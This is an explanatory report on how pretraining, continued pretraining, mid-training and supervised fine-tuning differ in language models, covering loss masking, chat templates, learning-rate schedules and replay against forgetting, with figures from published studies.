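# Continued pretraining, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning: what each stage changes in a language model

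## The stages of training and what they are called

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next. Developers train it in stages. The first and longest stage teaches it to predict many kinds of text. Later stages continue the training on less text, chosen more carefully, until the model can hold a conversation or carry out a task. Researchers have not agreed on names for all of these stages.

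A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Its predictions depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, which start out random. Training repeats one operation many times. The model gives its probabilities for the next token at every position in a passage. A formula compares them with the tokens that actually follow and returns the loss, a number that is high when the model gave the right token little chance. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of that adjustment. Nobody has to label the text, as the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains, because each token serves as the correct answer for the text before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute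 for AI, in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Each adjustment to the smaller model used about 4 million tokens, and the first stage alone took about 1.4 million adjustments.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and every later stage begins by loading one. Later training changes the same weights that earlier training set, so it can cause forgetting, in which the model gets worse at predicting the earlier kind of text or begins to fail at tasks it could do before. Developers limit forgetting with replay, mixing some of the earlier data into the new data.

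### One prompt, two models

A base model has only learned to predict text, so it continues a request as text rather than responding to it as a request. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might write about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting how the text would continue on a random web page. InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth for everyone to see.

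Newer base models behave the same way. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) reports a test of Ministral-3-8B-Base, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2025. Given the prompt "List three causes of World War I.", the model produced a page from a homework-help site, complete with user names, ID numbers and posting times.

These comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT went through reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning on example replies, so the Moon example shows the combined effect of all the training after pretraining. In the New Mexico demonstration, the two models received slightly different text. The base model was given the bare prompt, while the fine-tuned model was given the prompt inside a chat template, the fixed layout that turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens and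 marks who is speaking.

### The stages one by one

Pretraining starts from random weights and uses the largest and most general body of text the developer can assemble, including web pages, academic papers and code. The developer still selects heavily from this text. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and kept 9.7 billion after filtering and removing duplicates. Current models are pretrained on trillions of tokens. The purpose is breadth, and the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and what many kinds of document look like.

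Continued pretraining starts from a pretrained checkpoint and keeps the same task, predicting the next token, but on newly chosen text, such as medical papers, legal documents or a language that the first stage covered badly. The purpose is to shift the model's predictions towards the new material. A run of any size counts as continued pretraining. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, a study of Nepali from October 2026, trained small models on a few hundred million tokens, whereas Raschka points out that a long run can use more text than the whole original corpus of a small model.

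Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training that the developer plans from the outset. It usually mixes specialised text, such as mathematics, code, questions with answers and very long documents, into general text. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) places it in a "computational middle ground" and lists two of its aims as covering new domains and extending the context (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The context of the Olmo 3 models, for instance, grew from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000 in this part of their training.

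Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a base model, which in recent practice has often been through mid-training. Its purpose is to make the model treat a request as something to answer. The model trains on example requests paired with the replies it should give, and the loss is usually computed only on the replies. People call this instruction tuning when the requests cover many tasks. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes an open model with 3 billion weights and reports 1.8 billion tokens of SFT data.

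Post-training covers everything after pretraining and mid-training, mainly SFT and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as one that tests whether a mathematical answer is correct.

### Disagreement over the names

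Most researchers use "pretraining" and "supervised fine-tuning" in much the same way, but they agree less on what to call the training in between. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, observe that mid-training has no standard definition. For their own experiments, they define it as any intermediate phase, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, whose data is more specialised than before but still includes general text. Continued pretraining is then the limiting case with no general text. This definition suits their study, which compares a mix of 20% code with a complete switch to code. It also makes the difference between mid-training and continued pretraining one of degree, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that developers often implement both as more next-token training.

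*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mid-training from continued pretraining partly by schedule. Mid-training carries on from the learning rate of pretraining and deliberately keeps some of its data, while continued pretraining adds domain text without regard to either. The survey also found that developers use the term "mid-training" differently. For phi-3.5 it meant a phase for adding languages and long documents, for Yi-Lightning a period of controlled change in the data, and for OLMo 2 a combination of falling learning rate and new data mixes. The OLMo 2 report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), is itself inconsistent, since it labels a dataset "midtrain" and, a few lines later, places the same data in the final phase of pretraining.

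Published work doesn't consistently follow either definition. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) applies the name "continued pretraining" to a run on 1 GB of Nepali and 1 GB of English, so half of the text was not in the new language. Hugging Face uses "mid-training" for a two-part stage of SmolLM3's training. One part consisted of 35 billion tokens of worked reasoning, and the company lists no general web text among the sources. The training schedule doesn't reliably distinguish the two terms either. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a recipe for models that carry out long tasks with tools, describes midtraining that keeps 20% replay, as Tu and colleagues would expect, but starts from a base model whose training had already converged, with a fresh warm-up and then a constant learning rate. Some writers treat the two terms as synonyms.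 *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites a study of "continued pre-training" as evidence for what mid-training can do, without mentioning the difference in terms.

From here on, this report uses "continued pretraining" for any further next-token training of an already pretrained model on newly chosen text, however much older text stays in the mix. Mid-training is continued pretraining that a developer plans between pretraining and post-training. Liu and colleagues report that mid-training does better than continued pretraining. In this report's terms, they compared two data mixes for continued pretraining, one with general text and one without.

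### How the stages came about

In most language research from about 2018, a team pretrained a network on unlabelled text and then fine-tuned it on labelled examples of a single task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tested whether a further round of pretraining between these two steps would help. They took RoBERTa, a model pretrained on 160 GB of text, and trained it further on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews. Each run made one pass over 2.1 to 8.1 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on eight classification tasks, two for each domain.

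The gains were largest where the new text differed most from what RoBERTa had already been trained on. The score for classifying why one computer science paper cites another rose from 63.0 to 75.4, though this figure is rough because the test set had only 139 examples. The score for sorting news articles by topic did not change. To test whether any additional text would have helped as much, Gururangan and colleagues also adapted the model to an irrelevant domain, and on most tasks it then did worse than with no adaptation. They named the method domain-adaptive pretraining, and their paper already uses the phrase "continued pretraining" throughout. RoBERTa was trained to fill in words hidden at random positions in a text, not to predict the next token, so these results are only a loose guide to present-day models.

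Instruction tuning followed in 2021 and 2022. Two early projects, FLAN and T0, fine-tuned models to follow instructions using existing academic datasets. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) used requests from customers instead. Contractors wrote the replies they wanted to see and ranked several outputs for the same request. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written replies and used the rankings to train the scoring model for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. This training also made the model worse at some academic tasks, a form of forgetting that OpenAI reduced by mixing a small amount of GPT-3's original data back in.

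The planned middle stage is the most recent addition, and its size varies a good deal between models. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects the published figures. MiniCPM's middle stage used 20 billion tokens, after 1 trillion in general pretraining. DeepSeek-V3's used 120 billion, all for longer context, after 14.8 trillion. Qwen3's used 5 trillion tokens of higher-quality text after 30 trillion, and then hundreds of billions more for long documents.

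### How large the stages are

Two open models are documented in enough detail to examine closely. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) sorted the training data of both into the same three groups.

| Tokens | Olmo 3 7B | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Middle stages | 150 billion | 3.2 trillion |
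| Post-training | 45 billion | 37.5 billion |

Post-training is less than 1% of pretraining in both columns. The middle row is about 2.5% of pretraining for Olmo 3 and 40% for SmolLM3, but most of that gap comes from how the stages are named. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count as pretraining only the first of the three phases that Hugging Face includes in it. By Hugging Face's labels, SmolLM3 had about 11.2 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by mid-training on 100 billion tokens for long context and 35 billion for reasoning. The model went through the reasoning data four times, so it processed about 240 billion tokens in mid-training. That is roughly 2% of pretraining, close to the Olmo 3 figure.

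The bottom row has the same problem. The 37.5 billion tokens for SmolLM3 appear to include the 35 billion tokens of reasoning data that Hugging Face assigns to mid-training. Without those, only about 2.5 billion remain. The 45 billion for Olmo 3 matches the figure Ettinger and colleagues list for SFT of the Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. SFT of the Instruct version, which answers directly, used 3.4 billion.

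Token counts also understate the work in the last stage, post-training. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation. Mid-training took a day and a half of that. Post-training took about nine days because the team ran the post-training stages several times to find good settings.

The difference in scale between the first stage and the last has shaped how people think about them. OpenAI argued in 2022 that because its later training of GPT-3 used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, it could teach the model little that was new and was better thought of as "unlocking" abilities the model already had. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss a stronger version from 2023, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that later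 training teaches it which format to use with people. They object that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, so supporters and critics were often measuring different things.

Size alone cannot settle the matter. A single example reply can contain a fact that is new to the model, and Raschka accepts that instruction tuning can add some domain knowledge this way. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the mid-training mix, so a stage supposedly meant to add knowledge also included examples of how to respond. Practitioners nonetheless tend to say that continued pretraining sets what the model knows and fine-tuning sets how it responds, a claim specific enough to test.

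## The training objective: one loss applied to different text

Every training stage before reinforcement learning, including continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, calculates the loss in the same way. Developers change the text and choose which of its tokens count toward the loss.

### The formula

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, write every training example as a sequence of tokens z, with a weight w attached to each token. Training then minimises

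L = −(1/T) Σ wᵢ log p(zᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next, and the sum runs over a batch, the group of examples used for one update of the model. T is the number of tokens in the batch, excluding those in a request. Researchers call L the weighted negative log-likelihood, or cross-entropy. A term is zero when the model is certain of the right token and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

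The loss mask gives each token a weight of 0 or 1 in the loss. In pretraining and mid-training, every token of a document has weight 1. In supervised fine-tuning, the tokens of the request have weight 0 and the tokens of the reply have weight 1. The loss formula has no terms specific to facts or behavior.

The model still uses tokens with a weight of 0 as context, so each prediction of the reply depends on the request. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a proposal for a new model design, states that tokens from the user and from tools still update the model's internal state, and that the corrections that start from the reply flow back through that state. Fine-tuning can therefore change how a model processes requests, although the loss does not measure how well it would write one.

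### Why a lower loss means a closer fit

Suppose a certain passage in the training text continues with "penicillin" 70% of the time and with "amoxicillin" 30% of the time. A model that gives these words probabilities q and 1 − q has an average loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. Its minimum is 0.61, at exactly q = 0.7.

That 0.61 is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that no model can remove. The excess above it (0.08 for the first model, 0.15 for the second) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's. The entropy depends only on the text, so it stays constant as the model changes, and lowering the loss lowers the divergence by the same amount. As Song and colleagues note, the two therefore have the same gradient, which determines the direction in which training moves the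 weights.

The loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. If three in ten documents contain an error at a given point, the ideal model gives that error a probability of 30% there. The same holds in fine-tuning, where the frequencies come from the example replies.

The stages differ in which distribution the model has to match. Song and colleagues treat a document as the completion of an empty prompt, so pretraining fits the probability of the text as a whole. Fine-tuning fits the probability of a reply given a request, which *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) calls "just conditional probability estimation". A basic rule of probability connects the two:

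log p(request and reply) = log p(request) + log p(reply | request)

If a developer trains on a conversation as though it were a document, both terms on the right count. The mask deletes the first.

### A worked example

A medical text contains the sentence "Strep throat is treated with penicillin." A fine-tuning set contains the question "What treats strep throat?" with the reply "Penicillin", followed by a token that ends the turn. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and "Penicillin" stands for a single token.

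| Token in the exchange | Weight | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0 | not counted | not counted |
| "Penicillin" | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| End of turn | 1 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Mean loss | | 3.11 | 0.40 |

The first loss is the average of −log 0.02 = 3.91 and −log 0.10 = 2.30. The second averages 0.69 and 0.11.

A model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. When a token in the training text has weight 1, the gradient pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability. Tokens that the model already predicts well therefore contribute little. The push on "Penicillin" falls from 0.98 at the start to 0.5 at the end, and the push on the end-of-turn token falls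 from 0.90 to 0.10.

Training on the sentence in the medical text corrects the model's prediction at each word. "Throat" becomes more likely after "Strep", "treated" after "Strep throat is", and "penicillin" after everything before it, so the whole statement becomes more probable as a piece of text. In the question-and-answer pair, only "Penicillin" and the end-of-turn token count toward the loss. Training on the pair makes "Penicillin" more probable as a reply to that question and makes stopping more probable once the reply is complete. The medical text has no equivalent of the end-of-turn token, because a textbook usually continues after one sentence about strep throat.

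Without the mask, training on the pair would also make the model more likely to write "What treats strep throat?" at the start of a user's turn. Both kinds of text contain the same fact, but we need experiments, not just the formula, to find out whether a model that has learned it from one will produce it in the other.

Weights can also take values other than 0 and 1. *PriFT* (2026) lists several recent fine-tuning methods that set each token's weight by how probable the model already finds it or how uncertain the model is about it. One of them, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, uses the token's current probability as its weight. In the example, this reduces the push on "Penicillin" from 0.98 to about 0.02, but the push on the end of the turn only from 0.90 to 0.09. Such a method mostly strengthens what the model was already likely to write, which may protect older abilities but is an odd choice for teaching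 a new fact.

The weight each token gets in the loss can matter in pretraining documents too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical ability out of a model by filtering its pretraining data. Filtering single tokens reduced that ability as much as filtering whole documents and did less harm to other abilities. In their largest models, token filtering slowed learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in compute would have. Choosing which tokens count toward the loss is therefore a powerful tool at any stage, and it is associated with fine-tuning only by convention.

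### Chat templates and special tokens

A chat template turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens. For the strep throat exchange, a typical template produces a marker that opens the turn, the word "user", the question and a marker that closes the turn. The reply follows in the same format, with "assistant" in place of "user". The markers are special tokens that do not occur in ordinary text, so they cannot be mistaken for part of a message.

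The finished model is still continuing a text when someone uses it. The software fills in the template up to the opening of the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. When the model produces the closing marker, the software stops the generation and shows the user the text in between.

The closing marker therefore has to count in the loss. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) explicitly applies the loss to it so that the model learns to end its turns. Developers add padding, filler tokens that bring the examples in a batch to equal length, and exclude it from the loss. If the same token serves as both padding and end marker, the end marker can accidentally be excluded too, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warned that such a model may not learn to stop properly. New special tokens also need new entries in the model's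 embedding layer, the table that holds a list of numbers for each vocabulary item. These entries were not trained during pretraining, so the model learns what the markers mean only from later data.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a template error made during the development of SmolLM3. The training data included conversations in which a system message, an instruction placed before the first turn, told the assistant to play a character such as a vampire. A bug deleted the system message from every example but left the in-character replies. Because the loss fits replies to the context actually present, the model was trained to produce these replies without the instruction that explained them. It ignored requests to act like a pirate and tended to switch character in the middle of a conversation. The team noticed this only by chatting with the model, since fixing the bug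 had no effect on its benchmark scores.

When a conversation has several assistant turns, developers also choose which of them the loss covers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint on the same data mix. For the model that answers directly, the loss covers every assistant turn. For the model that reasons first, it covers only the last assistant turn and its reasoning, and the developers split each conversation into up to five examples ending at different turns so that the model also trains on earlier replies. When the data shows an agent using tools, the tool results usually have weight 0, like the user's messages. For example, *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) applies the loss to the agent's reasoning, replies and actions, and treats everything the agent observed as context.

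### Packing and averaging

Most training examples are shorter than the sequence length a model trains on. Padding the rest wastes computation, so developers pack several examples into one sequence. In pretraining they do this by default. A packed sequence might place the sentence about strep throat after an unrelated page on football. To keep documents separate, *Recurrent Looped Transformer* resets the model's state at the start of each one and prevents the model from using tokens from the others.

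Hugging Face found that packing sped up fine-tuning three- to fivefold, but each weight update then covered up to 33 times as many tokens, so one pass over the data contained far fewer updates. With a small dataset, some scores fell markedly. Packing can also cut an example short. Some packing strategies truncate examples that don't fit or split them across sequences, and a reply that loses its last tokens also loses its closing marker. The Mellum 2 developers dropped examples that did not fit their sequences of 131,072 tokens.

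How the loss is averaged also affects what a model learns. Under the formula of Song and colleagues, a reply of 1,000 tokens has a hundred times the influence of a reply of ten. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* also gives longer demonstrations more weight, whereas *Recurrent Looped Transformer* averages within each example first, so short and long replies have equal weight. In Hugging Face's first data mix for SmolLM3, one collection of long worked solutions made up 0.9% of the examples but 10.8% of the tokens. The company therefore recommends balancing a mix by tokens.

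### Learning rate, passes and amount of data

The stages differ in settings such as the learning rate. Hugging Face puts the best rate for fine-tuning at a tenth of the pretraining rate or less. Large updates can make a trained model forget what it has learned, a risk that doesn't arise when training starts from random weights. For SmolLM3, rates of 0.000003 and 0.00001 worked better than larger ones, and scores on competition mathematics dropped sharply above 0.00001. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* lists 0.00002 as the default in the company's software.

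Fine-tuning data is scarce, so developers often train on it several times. The same software makes three passes by default. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) made five passes over a set of 1,000 examples, two over 52,000 and one over 150,000. Compared with one pass, five passes over SmolLM3's first data mix raised the average score by only a few points but nearly doubled the score on a programming test. That mix held 76 million tokens, about one for every 145,000 tokens of pretraining.

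These settings are separate from the objective, and a developer could train on either kind of data at any learning rate and for any number of passes. But they complicate comparisons between the stages. If a model learns something from documents but not from example replies, the cause may be either the format of the data or the fact that one run was longer and used larger steps.

### How much the mask matters

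Masking the request is a convention that not all training follows. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 200 million tokens of plain documents and conversations in a chat template. They computed the loss on every token, including the requests, to keep the pretraining objective. Hugging Face's software masks the request by default when the data consists of prompts and completions. When the same exchange is stored as a list of messages, the software computes the loss on the whole exchange unless the developer switches on an option. Two people may therefore fine-tune on identical conversations with different losses without knowing it.

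A base model can evidently learn to write either the user's or the assistant's turns, depending on which turns the mask includes in the loss. Developers normally score the assistant's turns. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a model to simulate users by scoring the user's turns in about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and giving the model a short summary of what each user wanted. The model was tested on real users' messages from conversations held back from training. With the summary provided, perplexity was 48 for the base model Llama 3 8B, 21 for its assistant version and 4.3 for the new model. Perplexity is e raised to the mean loss, so lower values mean better prediction. Starting from the base model also worked better than starting from the assistant.

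In ordinary practice, the choice is less extreme. Developers compute the loss on the replies alone or on the requests as well. The effects are smaller, and studies disagree about them. Hugging Face found that masking the user's turns, which excludes them from the loss, improved SmolLM3's scores by just a few points. The gain was largest on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Hugging Face suspects that the model trained with masking was less inclined to restate the prompt.

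Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested ten loss weights for the request, from 0 (full masking) to 1, on two models and three datasets. They note that OpenAI's fine-tuning service once used a default weight of 0.01 and removed the setting in January 2024. The weight had no significant effect on two of the datasets, where the replies were several times longer than the requests. They built the third dataset artificially, by reversing examples so that the model had to guess the question from the answer, and its replies averaged only 8% of the length of the requests. On this dataset, a weight of about 0.24 was best overall, and full masking nearly always gave the worst result on the seven benchmarks where a pattern was visible. The gain reached about twenty points on tests of long answers but stayed under two points on multiple-choice and short-answer tests. They ran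 each setting once.

Their explanation is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. A masked model with only a few short replies to learn from soon memorises them, and including the requests in the loss gives it more text to learn from. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, found direct signs of this. They trained Llama 2 7B on 1,030 examples with and without loss on the requests, then measured the loss on the replies alone. Including the requests raised the loss on the training replies slightly, from 1.37 to 1.45, but lowered the loss on replies from another dataset from 1.32 to 1.17.

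Shi and colleagues also saw the largest benefits where requests were long and replies short. On one such dataset, the share of replies that a judging model preferred to a reference reply rose from 4.4% to 9.8%. With the 1,030 examples, it did not change. Scores on 18 older language tasks rose with all seven datasets, but in most cases they stayed below the base model's score before fine-tuning, so much of that gain was reduced forgetting. Shi and colleagues do not propose dropping the mask in general.

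Chatterjee and colleagues make the boldest case against it, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They trained 525 models, varying the weights of request and reply separately in steps of 0.2, for five base models and three datasets. The usual mask was never the best setting on average, and the best setting beat it by a mean of 6.55%. But with 35 settings to choose from, a given one would miss first place in all fifteen comparisons about two times in three even if every setting were equally good. The gains were also very uneven, above 10% in six comparisons and below 5% in the other nine. In one comparison, the best setting for Mistral 7B gave the request zero weight, as the usual mask does, and differed only in giving the reply a lower weight. That is the ordinary masked loss multiplied by a constant, yet it scored 1.57% higher, so differences of this size evidently arise without any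 change in which tokens count.

The six large gains are harder to dismiss, but the study does not show when to expect them. Chatterjee and colleagues report that higher request weights suit data with relatively long replies, the opposite of what the two earlier studies found. Their evidence is a Spearman rank correlation of 0.5 across three datasets, which is the weakest correlation possible with three untied data points. They also found that the average best request weight was highest on IFEval, at 0.48, whereas Hugging Face had found that masking the request helped most on that test. Both results could be right if an intermediate weight works better than either extreme, or the models and data may differ too much to compare.

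In their experiments, masked fine-tuning usually left the probability of the example replies almost unchanged and lowered the probability of the requests, so the model's predictions of user text changed even though that text had a weight of 0 in the loss. Models trained only on requests, with no loss on any reply, often followed instructions better than the base model. With the largest dataset, they improved on every benchmark except AlpacaEval, in which a judging model compares each reply with a reference reply.

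These controlled studies used models of at most 13 billion weights and datasets from 2023 and 2024. In most of their comparisons, including the requests in the loss changed scores by only a few points. It sometimes helped considerably more when replies were much shorter than requests. Masking the user's turns matters most when they contain something the model should never write.

### Learning from recorded text

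Pretraining, continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning all train the model on what Song and colleagues call "static data", so the model never sees the results of its own actions. When a model in fine-tuning predicts the fifth token of a reply, it is given the first four tokens of the recorded reply, even if it would have written different ones. In use, it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes it has made.

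In the strep throat example, "Amoxicillin" would also be a correct answer, since doctors use it to treat strep throat too, but training provides no signal that it is correct because the recorded text has a different word. The gradient lowers the score of every token other than the recorded one in proportion to its probability. If the model gives "Amoxicillin" a high probability, its score therefore falls more than that of a nonsensical answer with almost no probability. Recordings of agents have the same limit. They include what a tool returned after the demonstrator's action, but not what would have happened after a different action.

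Reinforcement learning scores text that the model itself has written. Song and colleagues show that one version, in which a check marks each reply as right or wrong, fits the same formula as the other stages. Wrong replies get a weight of 0, and right ones get a weight of 1 divided by the share that were right. If four replies in sixteen are right, each of the four gets a weight of 4. Song and colleagues used the formula to build a single trainer that can mix all the stages. In this scheme, reinforcement learning differs from the other stages because it uses text that a recent copy of the model has just produced and a check has just judged.

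Fine-tuning data can come close to this. Zhao and colleagues had each base model write its own training documents and reasoning. A second model rejected the poor ones and gave feedback, and the base model could try again up to three times. But the writing and selection all happened before training, and the text stayed fixed once training began.

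## How continued pretraining shifts what a model predicts

Continued pretraining uses the same loss formula as pretraining but on different text, so the model's probabilities move towards the frequencies in the new text. After a few billion tokens of court judgments, the model gives "held that" a much higher probability of following "The court" than it did after pretraining on general web pages. Its predictions for other kinds of text can get worse, because they depend on the same weights and the loss is computed only on the new text.

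Continued pretraining can make a model much worse at predicting the kind of text it was first trained on. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) took a model with 405 million weights, pretrained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection, and trained it on 200 billion tokens of German web pages. Its loss on held-out text from the Pile rose from 2.17 to 3.56, or from a perplexity of about 9 to about 35. The English pretraining did help the model learn German, since its loss on German ended at 1.11, slightly better than the 1.17 of a model trained on the same German text from random weights.

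### Setting up a run

The first choice is which checkpoint to start from. Most people have to use the final weights that a developer has released, which were saved after the learning rate had fallen to a small value. A developer with access to earlier checkpoints can start from one of those instead. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how DeepSeek continued training DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion tokens from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate had come down. Released models also often lack the optimiser state, the running averages of past gradients that training uses to scale each update. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore reset that state at the start of every stage.

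The developer then chooses the new text and how much general text to mix with it. Published shares of general text vary widely. Tu and colleagues report that Llama 3's developers gave the existing mix a weight of 70% and new datasets 30%. Mo and colleagues report that pretraining data made up 60% of the mix in the Zamba model's second phase. DeepSeek used 30% replay in the run above. Strict replay requires the original training data, which few companies publish, so outsiders usually substitute another general dataset.

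When the number of training tokens is fixed, each replayed token takes the place of a new one. A 200-billion-token run with 25% replay includes only 150 billion tokens of German. Ibrahim and colleagues compare all their runs on this basis, so runs with replay get no extra computation.

The developer sets aside samples of both the old and the new text and tracks the loss on each. The fall in loss on the new text measures adaptation, and the rise on the old text measures forgetting. A rise of 0.1 means that the probability the model assigns to the correct token has fallen by about 10%, as a geometric average.

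### Raising and lowering the learning rate

In pretraining, developers usually raise the learning rate over a short warm-up and then lower it along half a cosine wave:

η = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πs)

Here η is the learning rate, and s goes from 0 at the end of the warm-up to 1 at the end of training. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, the rate fell from 0.0003 to 0.00003. A run that continues at the lower rate takes small steps and adapts slowly. Re-warming raises the rate again at the start of the new run, and re-decaying lowers it again by the end. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023), an early study of the method on a model with 410 million weights, contrasted it with an older proposal to limit forgetting by lowering the rate further each time new data arrives.

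Ibrahim and colleagues compared holding the learning rate at its minimum with re-warming and re-decaying it. Holding it at the minimum caused the least forgetting, but when the new text was German, the model also adapted least. Re-warming and re-decaying reached a clearly lower loss on the new text but caused more forgetting of the old. Halving or doubling the original peak rate shifted the balance between adaptation and forgetting only slightly. Varying the warm-up from zero to 2% of the run made almost no difference after 50 billion tokens.

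They also found that re-warming the learning rate can itself cause forgetting, so they propose schedules that hold the rate constant at a fairly high level across several datasets and lower it only when somebody needs a finished model. With such a schedule, the developer also doesn't have to choose the number of training tokens in advance.

The best rate depends on how well the checkpoint already predicts the new text. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, turn this into a calculation. They train small models on the new mix at many settings and fit a curve to the results, L(C) = L₀ + αC^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation, L₀ is the loss that no amount of training removes, and α and γ are fitted constants. They then measure the checkpoint's loss on the new mix, L_init, and solve the curve for

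C_pre = (α / (L_init − L₀))^(1/γ)

This is the computation a model would have needed to reach the same loss if it had trained on the new mix from the start. Adding the computation planned for the run gives a total. A second fitted curve gives the best learning rate for that total, and the best rate falls as the total grows.

The method's recommended learning rate for a model with 8 billion weights was 0.00005, and the model trained at that rate averaged 51.3 across a set of benchmarks. At ten times that rate, it averaged 47.6, and its score on the school mathematics test GSM8K was 31.1 instead of 40.7. A somewhat lower rate, 0.00003, gave an average of 51.0, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The results are therefore much stronger evidence for avoiding a rate that is far too high than for the exact rate recommended. General text made up 82% of the training mix, and Zhou and colleagues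 accept that a very narrow domain might need its own calibration.

Training at a lower learning rate takes more steps. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained tiny English models on Spanish until all of them reached the same Spanish loss. The models with lower rates forgot less English, but once the rate was already low, halving it doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting.

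### The drop when the data changes

A model can get worse for a while just after the switch to new text. When Ibrahim and colleagues skipped the warm-up, the validation loss briefly spiked before it settled. They attribute this to the combination of a large learning rate, noisy gradients from unfamiliar text, and an optimiser that had just lost its running averages. A short warm-up prevented the spike but made no difference to the final result.

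Liu and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2024), who describe a similar drop and recovery when a model moves to a new domain and call it the "stability gap". Faroz (2025), in *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models*, lists the remedies Guo and colleagues proposed: making several passes over a smaller subset, filtering more strictly for quality, and mixing in some of the original data.

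Because of the drop, a developer who compares a model with its starting checkpoint too early in a short trial run may abandon a good dataset. Comparing two trial runs at the same point in training is safer. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend doing this to choose a replay share, because the differences between shares show up very early.

### How much replay is enough

Ibrahim and colleagues repeated their German run with six replay shares. Before the run, the loss on the Pile was 2.17.

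| Replay share | Final loss on the Pile | Final loss on German |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Trained from scratch on both | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Making one training token in a hundred replayed English text prevented just over half of the forgetting. Making it one in four prevented almost 90% but made the German result 0.05 worse. A small amount of replay probably helps this much because badly predicted tokens change the weights most, so English text has the most effect when the model has forgotten the most English.

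With 25% replay, the average of the two losses equalled that of a model trained from scratch on both collections. Continued pretraining took 200 billion tokens, compared with 500 billion for training from scratch. The 200 billion excludes the first pretraining run, on the assumption that a pretrained model is already available.

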